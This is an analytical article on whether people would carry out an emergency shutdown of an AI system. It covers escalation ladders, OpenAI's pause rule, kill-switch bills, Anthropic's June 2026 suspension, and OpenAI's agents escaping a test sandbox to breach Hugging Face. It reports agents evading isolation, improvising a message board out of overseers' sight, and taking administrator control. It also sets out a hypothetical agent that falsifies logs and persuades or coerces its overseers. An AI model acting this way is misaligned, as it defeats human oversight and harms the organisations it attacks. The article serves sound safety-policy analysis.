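# Would the people responsible for shutting down an AI system do it in a crisis?

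## The people and steps between a shutdown order and a stopped AI system

A shutdown order is an instruction to pause, restrict or switch off an AI system because of danger. The system is usually a large model, a file of numbers (its weights) loaded onto computers in a data centre. Increasingly, it runs as an agent that takes long sequences of actions with little supervision, such as writing code or logging in to other companies' services. Researchers, governments and some of the companies that build these systems worry that an agent could pursue a goal nobody intended, and that someone would then have to stop it quickly.

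Engineers call the device for shutting down an AI system a kill switch, or emergency shutdown system. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) compare it with industrial safety systems, which halt a process at a refinery or chemical plant when hazardous conditions appear. In AI, a shutdown still depends mostly on people. Someone has to believe the alarm and give the order, and someone else, often at another company, has to carry it out.

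The authoriser is the person or body entitled to give a shutdown order, such as a head of security, a chief executive or a government minister. The executor is the person whose action stops the system, such as an on-call engineer or a data-centre operator. The chain of command is the people who pass the order from the authoriser to the executor. One engineer may fill both roles in a small incident, but in a large one the authoriser may not know who the executor is. Feldgoise and colleagues, who call executors "intervention owners", note that whoever has technical control of a switch need not be the AI's developer or owner.

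People in the chain can fail to stop a system that should be stopped (a missed stop) or stop one that should be left running (a false stop). False stops matter because hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on the system. If M is the harm of a missed stop, F is the harm of a false stop and p is the probability that the danger is real, stopping has the lower expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed stop would be ninety-nine times worse than a false one, the break-even point is a one per cent chance of real danger. Nobody will know these numbers precisely during a crisis, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why an alarm being probably false is not in itself a reason to leave a system running.

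### One shutdown, step by step

Suppose an AI company's agent, while doing a routine task, starts trying passwords on a machine outside the company's network. The first step is alerting whoever is on call, which happens when a monitoring program flags the attempts or the machine's owner phones to complain.

The on-call engineer, probably with a security specialist and a safety researcher, then has to judge whether the agent is misbehaving or the monitor is malfunctioning. This can take longer than expected, because AI companies run tests in which agents attack things, and an alarming log may record a test that is going as planned.

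Someone must then authorise the shutdown. If the on-call engineer has the right to end the run, the same person can authorise and execute it. Otherwise the decision goes to a manager, an executive or, if the trouble reaches beyond the company, a government. The order must then be passed back to someone who can carry it out, a step that is easy to overlook. Feldgoise and colleagues write that an authoriser may first need to find out where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them. If the authoriser gets the ownership wrong, a valid order goes to someone who cannot carry it out.

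An engineer may need only a few keystrokes to end the process, revoke the agent's credentials or take a machine offline. Someone, preferably a different person, then has to check that the system is off and that no copy is running elsewhere. Somebody also has to keep it off. The team whose work has stopped and its customers will want the system back, and there is always someone with the authority to restart it. If that person gives in after an hour and the fault is still there, the shutdown has failed, even if the earlier steps went well.

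### The escalation ladder

The first person asked to stop an AI system may not do it, or may not be able to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab issued on 28 October, arranges the possible responses as a ladder of six rungs. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the costliest and least precise. In the table, the deployer is the firm that puts a developer's model to use, and a colocation operator rents out data-centre space to other firms.

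| Rung | Action | Who must act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
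| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is "unwilling, unreachable, or compromised"; a court order could help but takes time |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must all act, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent reaches computers outside US jurisdiction |

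On the first three rungs, the people who act mostly work for the company that made the system, and they know what it is. From the fourth rung upwards, outsiders carry out the order. A data-centre operator asked to shut down a building has contracts with its tenants and may be unable to judge whether the danger is real. The operators that rung describes as unwilling, unreachable or compromised are also in quite different positions. An unwilling operator receives the order and refuses it, an unreachable one never receives it, and a compromised one may be acting on false information or under threat.

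The fifth rung is much harder, because one missed network path can be enough to keep the agent connected. If twenty network companies each have a 95 per cent chance of complying in time, and each decides independently, the chance that all twenty comply is about 36 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a shutdown that depends on many people can fail even when each of them is likely to act.

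Colgan and colleagues describe four ways every step short of the grid could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to, because the system is acting autonomously. The system may be compromised, so that its credentials and monitoring are used against the people who rely on them. Or people may not agree quickly enough that the system has crossed the threshold. They also argue that a capable AI could cause what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards or people fail at once for the same reason, by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the stop. If so, it would be a mistake to treat each additional step as an independent chance to stop the system.

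In the paper's deliberately modest example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It also gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's own monitoring does not detect the intrusions. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted agent. The scenario is hypothetical, and the ladder includes no estimate of how often an operator would be unwilling to shut a system down. The legal finding is firmer. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut the power both quickly and lawfully, and that if private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through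 the courts.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Most stops would therefore depend on the lower-level steps inside the company. OpenAI published its procedure for these steps in a technical report in August 2026. In July, its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The procedure begins with monitors that examine a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as deception, sabotage and attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims for the monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity becomes apparent. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those who respond may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the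 alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under a default-to-stop rule, the system pauses unless someone shows in time that the alarm is false. Ordinarily, an engineer who is unsure lets the run continue while waiting for better evidence, and that wait counts as a missed stop if the danger is real. With the rule, the system pauses if the engineer is unsure, and anyone who wants to keep it running has to make the case for doing so.

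The rule still depends on people, however. Responders have the "option" to end an experiment and are expected to pause it, which is a weaker safeguard than an automatic pause. In August, OpenAI was still building infrastructure to terminate evaluations automatically when paged staff do not respond within a short period, as well as tools to let responders halt evaluations quickly across the whole company. On 2 September it told two members of Congress that engineers were building automated shutdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the eventual aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

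OpenAI also listed "decision rights" in such incidents among the things it still had to clarify, including who may pause or terminate an activity and who may approve its restoration. The published procedure concerns training, testing and the company's internal use of its models. Pausing a test uses up some computing time and annoys a research team, whereas pausing a product could affect many millions of users. The report sets no 30-minute limit for pausing a product.

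### Who may order a stop from outside

Governments have begun to write rules for when a company does not stop its own AI system. Two American bills date from 23 July 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one days after OpenAI disclosed its cyber incident, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The other, the FRONTIER Act, is a broader bill on advanced AI, and its section 8 covers emergency orders. The European Union already has a comparable power under Article 93 of its AI Act.

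| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commission considers the measure necessary and appropriate |
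| Possible order | Stop running the model, cut off users, shut it down | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
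| Status | Bill | Bill | In force; the Commission has been able to use it since 2 August 2026 |

The two bills set different conditions for a shutdown order. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary must find that a qualifying event has already happened outside a structured test. These events include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss of control, which the bill defines as the pursuit of a goal that developer and operator did not intend. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires a prediction. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with a provisional order available on a preliminary determination.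 The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. This allows an earlier shutdown, but it requires an official to halt a valuable product because of harm that has not occurred.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) specifies how evidence would reach that official. The bill would license independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, for consideration of an emergency order. Although that is a tight deadline for an auditor, it is a very long time for an AI agent to be loose on a network.

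The AI Kill Switch Act does more to address the last steps. It would require a company to maintain the technical ability to shut its systems down and, after an order, to confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify the claim by audit, telemetry or on-site inspection. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

The bill's fines fall on the company, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and their effect would depend on the company's size. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day. A fine of $20 million a day would ruin a company of that size. A company earning $20 billion a year would lose a little over a third of its daily revenue, and its managers might consider paying for a few days if they thought the order mistaken. The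 FRONTIER Act's threat of prison would instead apply to individuals, including an engineer or executive who knew of the order and wilfully defied it.

Neither bill would resolve the Brown scenario. The mid-sized firm would probably fall below the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold, and the developer, which might well exceed it, has no control over the adapted agent. Colgan and colleagues complain more generally that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out that decision.

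A British amendment proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel came closer to meeting that complaint. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, when a security or operational compromise involving AI posed a catastrophic risk. The new clause was among those up for debate in the Commons on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Data-centre operators would have needed secure channels for receiving the order and regular emergency exercises in carrying it out. After a shutdown, they could not have reopened until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent a recurrence. If an operator broke these rules, the minister or someone the minister designated could have entered, closed the premises and turned off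 the systems.

In early September members of the House of Lords were pressing for similar powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea, and the Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It objected because blocking a model in Britain would not prevent others from developing or misusing it elsewhere (BBC report, reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That is a fair point about a danger that originates abroad, but it has much less force when the compromised machines are in a British data centre, which is the case Sobel's clause chiefly addressed. The government's opposition did not end the proposal, but it made enactment unlikely.

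In a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister for AI instead announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A few days later the government put forward its own clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical account, describes the clause's powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalise companies that do not comply. The clause was still before Parliament in late October.

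California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation" of a kill switch. That wording suggests the switch did not exist yet, and Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among recent proposals.

Of these government powers, only the Commission's is known to be in force. The Next Web reported in September that outsiders could not tell whether the Commission had used it, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about its use. The power applies to the market, so it may not cover an internal model that a company has never offered for sale. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the start of September, and Feldgoise and colleagues described it as a proposal on 12 November. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action on that bill after its referral to two House committees on the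 day it was introduced. OpenAI's pause rule is in effect, but it is company policy, which OpenAI can change.

### Four human failures

When an AI system that should be off is still running, and the shutdown mechanism works, an outsider may find it hard to tell why the people responsible didn't stop it. There are at least four possible reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The people on call may not recognise the danger. In the Brown scenario, the firm's staff see clean logs, and braver or more obedient staff would have done the same as they did. Better information would help them. A default-to-stop rule might also help, but only if something first raises an alarm.

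A separate problem is that someone may see that the danger may well be real and still not order a shutdown. They may fear being blamed for an unnecessary shutdown, or assume the decision belongs to someone more senior, who is meanwhile waiting for a recommendation. This is more likely when it is unclear who has the authority to decide, or when the legal trigger for a shutdown requires a forecast.

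Refusal occurs when the executor receives and understands a shutdown order but does not carry it out, perhaps because they think it mistaken or doubt that the person who gave it had the authority to do so. Contested legitimacy means that those who receive an order disagree about that authority. Refusal can also take the form of shirking, which means appearing to obey while delaying, doing the minimum or staying out of reach. An "unreachable" operator may have deliberately ignored the call, or may be asleep, in which case the fault lies with whoever planned the relay. Fines and prison terms mainly address refusal and do little when an engineer has not noticed anything wrong.

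The fourth failure is restarting the system before the danger has passed. An authoriser under pressure from customers, investors or their own staff can withdraw the shutdown order, and the executor who restarts the system is then following a valid instruction. Sobel's clause would have required an incident report and safeguards against a recurrence before a restart. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for an audit to confirm that a system is off, but has no test for deciding when it may be restarted.

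## The case that operators would carry out the order

The best-known refusals of orders involve soldiers and police told to shoot into crowds. An engineer told to stop an AI system is being asked to do much less. Stopping a process involves no violence, and the engineer doesn't have to face anyone while doing it. A hospital that relied on the model might be in trouble, but the harm would be indirect and unintended.

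Unlike a soldier's shot, a shutdown can be reversed, because the model's weights remain in storage and the company can load them again. This reduces the harm of a false stop and so lowers the break-even point. If a quick restart cuts that harm by nine-tenths, the break-even point in the earlier example drops from one per cent to about 0.1 per cent. An engineer who thinks the alarm is probably false could then obey without much reluctance.

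A shutdown may also need very few people. Clearing a city square can take hundreds of police officers, and the order fails if enough of them refuse, whereas one engineer with the right permissions can end a run. If five engineers have those permissions and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, all five will refuse only about 3 per cent of the time. By contrast, all twenty network companies on the fifth rung of the Brown ladder had to act, so a single refusal would have been enough to make that step fail. The assumption of independence is generous, though, because five engineers who share a manager and a group chat will probably talk to each other before any of them acts.

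Engineers also have their own reasons to obey. They could lose their jobs or even their freedom for defying a lawful order, and if the danger is real, it threatens them and their families too. Some may already want AI development to slow down. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, speculated in June 2026 that safety-minded staff at the AI company Anthropic might welcome a government order against their own product. Ball was referring to a real order, which is the best evidence that operators would comply.

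### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, a San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

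Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said the government first spent hours early on Friday 12 June asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. It also cites an Anthropic source who said the government telephoned at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Both models were still up when the deadline passed.

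Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence "until further notice" before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

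Lutnick named a general risk, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, but he left out the specific finding behind his concern. Anthropic had to work out from conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the cause, and it may not have been the only one. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.

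The letter left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone, cutting off a product it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Users had lost access by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter and about nine hours after the telephone call.

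Anthropic announced that it was complying with the order and said in the same statement that it disagreed. It had watched a demonstration of the jailbreak technique, which found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled models over such findings, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. It supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, but said this order had not followed one.

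Many outsiders doubted the order too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing Anthropic's position. The law firm Mayer Brown noted, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that the government had issued three advisory opinions that did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". But the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some people suspected a vendetta, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

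Although the order's legitimacy was contested, Anthropic obeyed it within an evening, without waiting for a judge. That is much stronger evidence than obeying an order everyone accepted would have been.

The penalties help to explain the speed. A wilful violation of export controls carries up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. That prison term is twice the maximum in the proposed FRONTIER Act, and the U.S. Code applies it to individuals, including anyone who aids and abets the offence. Civil fines can reach $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Nobody established how the government would have counted violations, but if it had counted each of ten thousand foreign users as a separate violation, the civil fines could have reached about $3.7 billion.

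### How the models came back

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June in a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

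By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models. In Anthropic's own tests, every other model it tried, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack that had alarmed Amazon. If those results are right, the jailbreak probably did not justify the shutdown.

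Restarting the software took about a day, but getting permission took eighteen days. An engineer weighing a shutdown order should not assume that a mistaken shutdown can be reversed in a few hours, and the nine-tenths saving imagined above looks optimistic when a cabinet secretary has to be persuaded.

### What a real crisis would lack

Fable had been public for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. A crisis might well involve a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year, and shutting that down would be much more disruptive. Anthropic's customers could also switch to its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Customers would still have that option in a crisis confined to one model, but not if a flaw affected all of a company's models.

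Anthropic's staff were dealing with a legal problem that Friday, with no visible emergency such as an agent breaking into power companies, and the models did nothing to prevent their own removal. It is unclear whether an emergency would make operators more or less likely to comply. An engineer who could see the damage would have a stronger reason to obey than any letter provides, but one with ambiguous logs might want to investigate first. The June case doesn't show what that second engineer would do, because nobody's compliance depended on reading the evidence correctly.

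The legal threat was unusually concrete, with a named official, cited statutes and the prospect of prison. In an emergency that unfolds over a few hours, a company might have to act before any such letter arrived. The events in June are some reason for optimism about speed. Colgan and colleagues found no quick and lawful way to cut the power to a data centre, but about a day after Jassy's call the Commerce Department issued an order that looked enforceable. However, an export licence is poorly suited to stopping a rogue agent, because it governs who may receive a technology. A company able to verify nationality could have complied fully while still serving Americans, and the order might not have covered a dangerous agent that only American staff used, on American computers.

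Finally, management was united in passing the order down, and the company acted on it together, even though Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thought it was wrong. This unity is probably the condition most likely to be missing in a real crisis, because the people at the top would be arguing about whether the danger existed at all, with no statute to settle the matter.

### The demand Anthropic refused

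A few months earlier, Anthropic had defied the same administration. Its terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 27 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

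Anthropic refused the Department of War's demand a day before the deadline. The Department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk" and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He accepted that the Department could choose another supplier and offered to help with a smooth transition.

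In response to Anthropic's refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk in early March, jeopardizing a $200 million contract (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*). Anthropic went to court. In late August Judge Rita Lin found one designation unlawful (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different rule, by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

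Commerce told Anthropic to withhold something, while the Pentagon told it to permit something. A company that wrongly obeys a shutdown order loses money and annoys its customers, but one that wrongly permits autonomous weapons may share the blame for deaths, which nobody can reverse. Amodei had also argued, in an essay published days before Lutnick's letter, that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment had found unacceptably risky. He disputed how Commerce used such a power, but he objected to the Pentagon's demand itself.

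The demands also differed legally. The Pentagon was negotiating a contract, which a supplier can lawfully turn down, and the Defense Production Act was only a threat when Amodei refused. After Lutnick's letter, continuing to serve foreign users could have been a crime.

The events of 12 June help to separate these explanations. In the morning and at 1 pm, officials asked Anthropic to take the models down, and Anthropic argued. After 5:21 pm they had a legal order for much the same thing, and Anthropic complied while continuing to argue. The company, the models and the disputed evidence were the same throughout, so the legal order probably made most of the difference.

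On the government's account, Anthropic declined for much of a day to withdraw Fable because it thought the danger was small, even though withdrawal was reversible and would have physically hurt no one. That account is a problem for the view that people will stop a system simply because stopping is easy. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a denial from a source close to Anthropic, who said the company never refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hold out. It had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and withdrawing Fable voluntarily might have looked like an admission that the safeguards had failed.

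Companies sometimes comply without a formal order. Some weeks before the June dispute, Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos soon after the government asked. A source close to Anthropic said the government had not threatened export controls, but the White House said it had made that threat over access by a foreign entity with Chinese ties. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Losing one customer or delaying a launch hurts a company much less than withdrawing a product already in use, and OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best models overnight.

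All of this concerns companies. The engineers who removed access on 12 June didn't have to choose between the law and their employer, because both required the same thing. A harder test would be a manager telling an engineer to leave Fable running after the letter arrived. An engineer who wilfully obeyed the manager could in principle have faced prison. But Lutnick had addressed the letter to Amodei and the government had not published it, so an engineer on shift that Friday night might have had only the manager's word for what it required.

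## The case that operators would hesitate, delay or be overruled

Because of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's staff did not have to decide how dangerous Fable was. In many emergencies, a few employees would have to make that judgement themselves after noticing something odd in a log and wondering whether to wake their manager. They might wait too long, or they might stop the system promptly but then be forced by colleagues, investors or customers to turn it back on.

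### Why people might put off stopping

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a late 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, is an early statement of this worry. It addresses whether anyone would use an off switch, leaving aside whether the switch would work. It argues that the people holding the switch would often work for the organisation that built the AI, so their pay and careers would depend on keeping it running. They would also be familiar with the reasons for leaving it on, while the reason for turning it off would be new to them and easy to explain away.

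Employees, shareholders and customers would each lose something definite in a shutdown, while the benefit of avoiding an unknown chance of an unknown disaster is spread over everyone on Earth. This imbalance could move the break-even point far above the one per cent in the earlier example, where a missed stop was ninety-nine times worse than a false one. Suppose the person authorising the shutdown bears all the harm from a false stop, through blame and lost income, but only one ninety-ninth of the harm from a missed one. The two mistakes are then equally bad for that person, who will wait until the danger is as likely as not. Few people would be that insulated, since anyone who let a disaster happen would also be blamed, but a much smaller imbalance would still push the threshold well above one per cent.

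Being right may not protect the person who authorises a shutdown either. If NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that the cold weather was dangerous. Similarly, if an engineer stops a dangerous agent before it does harm, the people who lost money from the shutdown might not be able to tell that the agent was dangerous.

A team can delay without any selfish motive, because it can nearly always find a sensible reason to wait for one more piece of evidence. Suppose stopping the system needlessly costs $2 million, there is a 2 per cent chance that the danger is real, and a real danger does $20 million of harm for every hour the system stays on. Stopping at once has an expected cost of about $2 million. Waiting an hour has an expected cost of $400,000, so waiting is better if an hour's investigation will settle the question.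 If it settles nothing, the same reasoning supports a second hour and then a third. After five hours the team has accepted about $2 million of expected harm, roughly the expected cost of stopping at once, and still has to decide whether to stop the system.

The essayist's examples of delay both involve hurricanes. Ray Nagin, the mayor of New Orleans, resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people did not get out. In 2022 NASA managers left the Artemis I rocket on its launch pad while they studied the forecasts, and by the time a hurricane was plainly coming they could no longer move it. These cases show that people delay, but the essayist chose them because the delay went badly, so they don't show how often people delay. NASA also calls off many launches because of the weather, but people are less likely to write essays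 about those decisions.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The essayist's main evidence is a fight over who ran OpenAI. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its strongest power was to replace the chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Four of OpenAI's six directors supported Altman's dismissal. According to Second Thoughts, whose account rests partly on rumour, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner had become convinced that Altman was too difficult to govern, but they lacked a majority until Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, joined them. They worried that he might change his mind, so they acted quickly and in secret. They had not prepared a persuasive explanation or won over the people whose support they would need.

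By the following week, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a job and made clear that his colleagues could follow him. Sutskever also signed the letter, so the other directors had been right to worry. Money was probably one of the employees' motives. Senior employees were about to sell shares in a deal that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and the essayist thought the deal would have collapsed without Altman.

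OpenAI announced Altman's return late on 21 November, less than five days after the board had dismissed him. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

As a shutdown order, the dismissal worked at first. The board had the formal authority, and Altman lost his job that Friday. But the board had no way to make the decision last when nine-tenths of the staff were prepared to leave. The essayist recommends giving the power to shut down an AI to a truly independent group, probably a government body, but OpenAI's board was already supposed to be independent of the company's investors. That independence gave the board the right to act against the investors' wishes, but it did not protect the board from how they and the staff responded.

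Dismissing a chief executive is only partly comparable to shutting down an AI system, though. A company needs its employees' cooperation every day, so their threat to leave puts immediate pressure on whoever made the decision. Once an engineer switches off an AI agent, it stays off while people argue. Staff who opposed the shutdown could threaten to resign, but someone would still have to give in and order a restart, which would take at least a little time.

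A reader commented that the essay had the story backwards. The reader argued that people gave the board the benefit of the doubt at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad, and turned against it only when it became clear that the board had no real reason. The reader concluded that switching off an AI would work, "but you better have an actual reason to do it." The essay offers some support for this view by quoting the journalist Ezra Klein, who had interviewed people on both sides and concluded that the dispute was a struggle for control and had nothing to do with safety. If so, nobody gave OpenAI's employees a warning of danger, and they never had to choose between heeding one and protecting their shares.

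This reply greatly weakens the essay's main example, but it assumes an authoriser in an emergency would have a convincing reason ready. The evidence might be ambiguous, secret or too technical to explain to hundreds of anxious colleagues in an afternoon. Lutnick did not give Anthropic a convincing reason in June 2026 either, and Anthropic obeyed him within hours. The difference was probably that he could threaten people with prison, while the OpenAI board could not punish anyone for taking a job at Microsoft. An authoriser with neither a convincing reason nor a credible penalty would be in the same position as the board.

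### What OpenAI's staff noticed in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence than the boardroom fight because it involved AI agents that were misbehaving and staff who could have stopped them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's technical report shows that people at the company noticed signs of trouble three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

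In late May, during earlier work, an internal team was the first to see an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared software service. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. This information did not reach everyone who needed it. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

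On 27 June a cybersecurity tool raised an alarm about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have taken the activity for a hacking test going as planned.

The responders seem to have made that decision because they saw the activity but did not think of it as dangerous. The pressures described in the Second Thoughts essay are a less likely explanation. Ending one test run would have been a minor loss, and nobody's fortune depended on the run, so even a small chance of real danger would have justified ending it.

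A week later, late on 4 July, the shared service crashed under the agents' heavy use. The next day responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its contents as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. Within about a day they had a rebuilt version running, and they reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. This was quick, competent work by the usual standards of computer security.

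However, stopping the service had not removed the agents' tendency to attack it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC the agents were on the internet again. This was a restart before the danger had passed. The staff had repaired the hole they knew about, but apparently nobody with the authority to keep the tests off had realized that the agents would look for another.

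Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Altman about the incident, complained that evaluations had continued both times OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity, on 27 June and 5 July. That is slightly unfair to the July responders, who did interrupt the work, though too briefly to make much difference. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the wider criticism is that OpenAI failed both to notice warning signs and to act on them. OpenAI's technical report concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while a company post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should" have.

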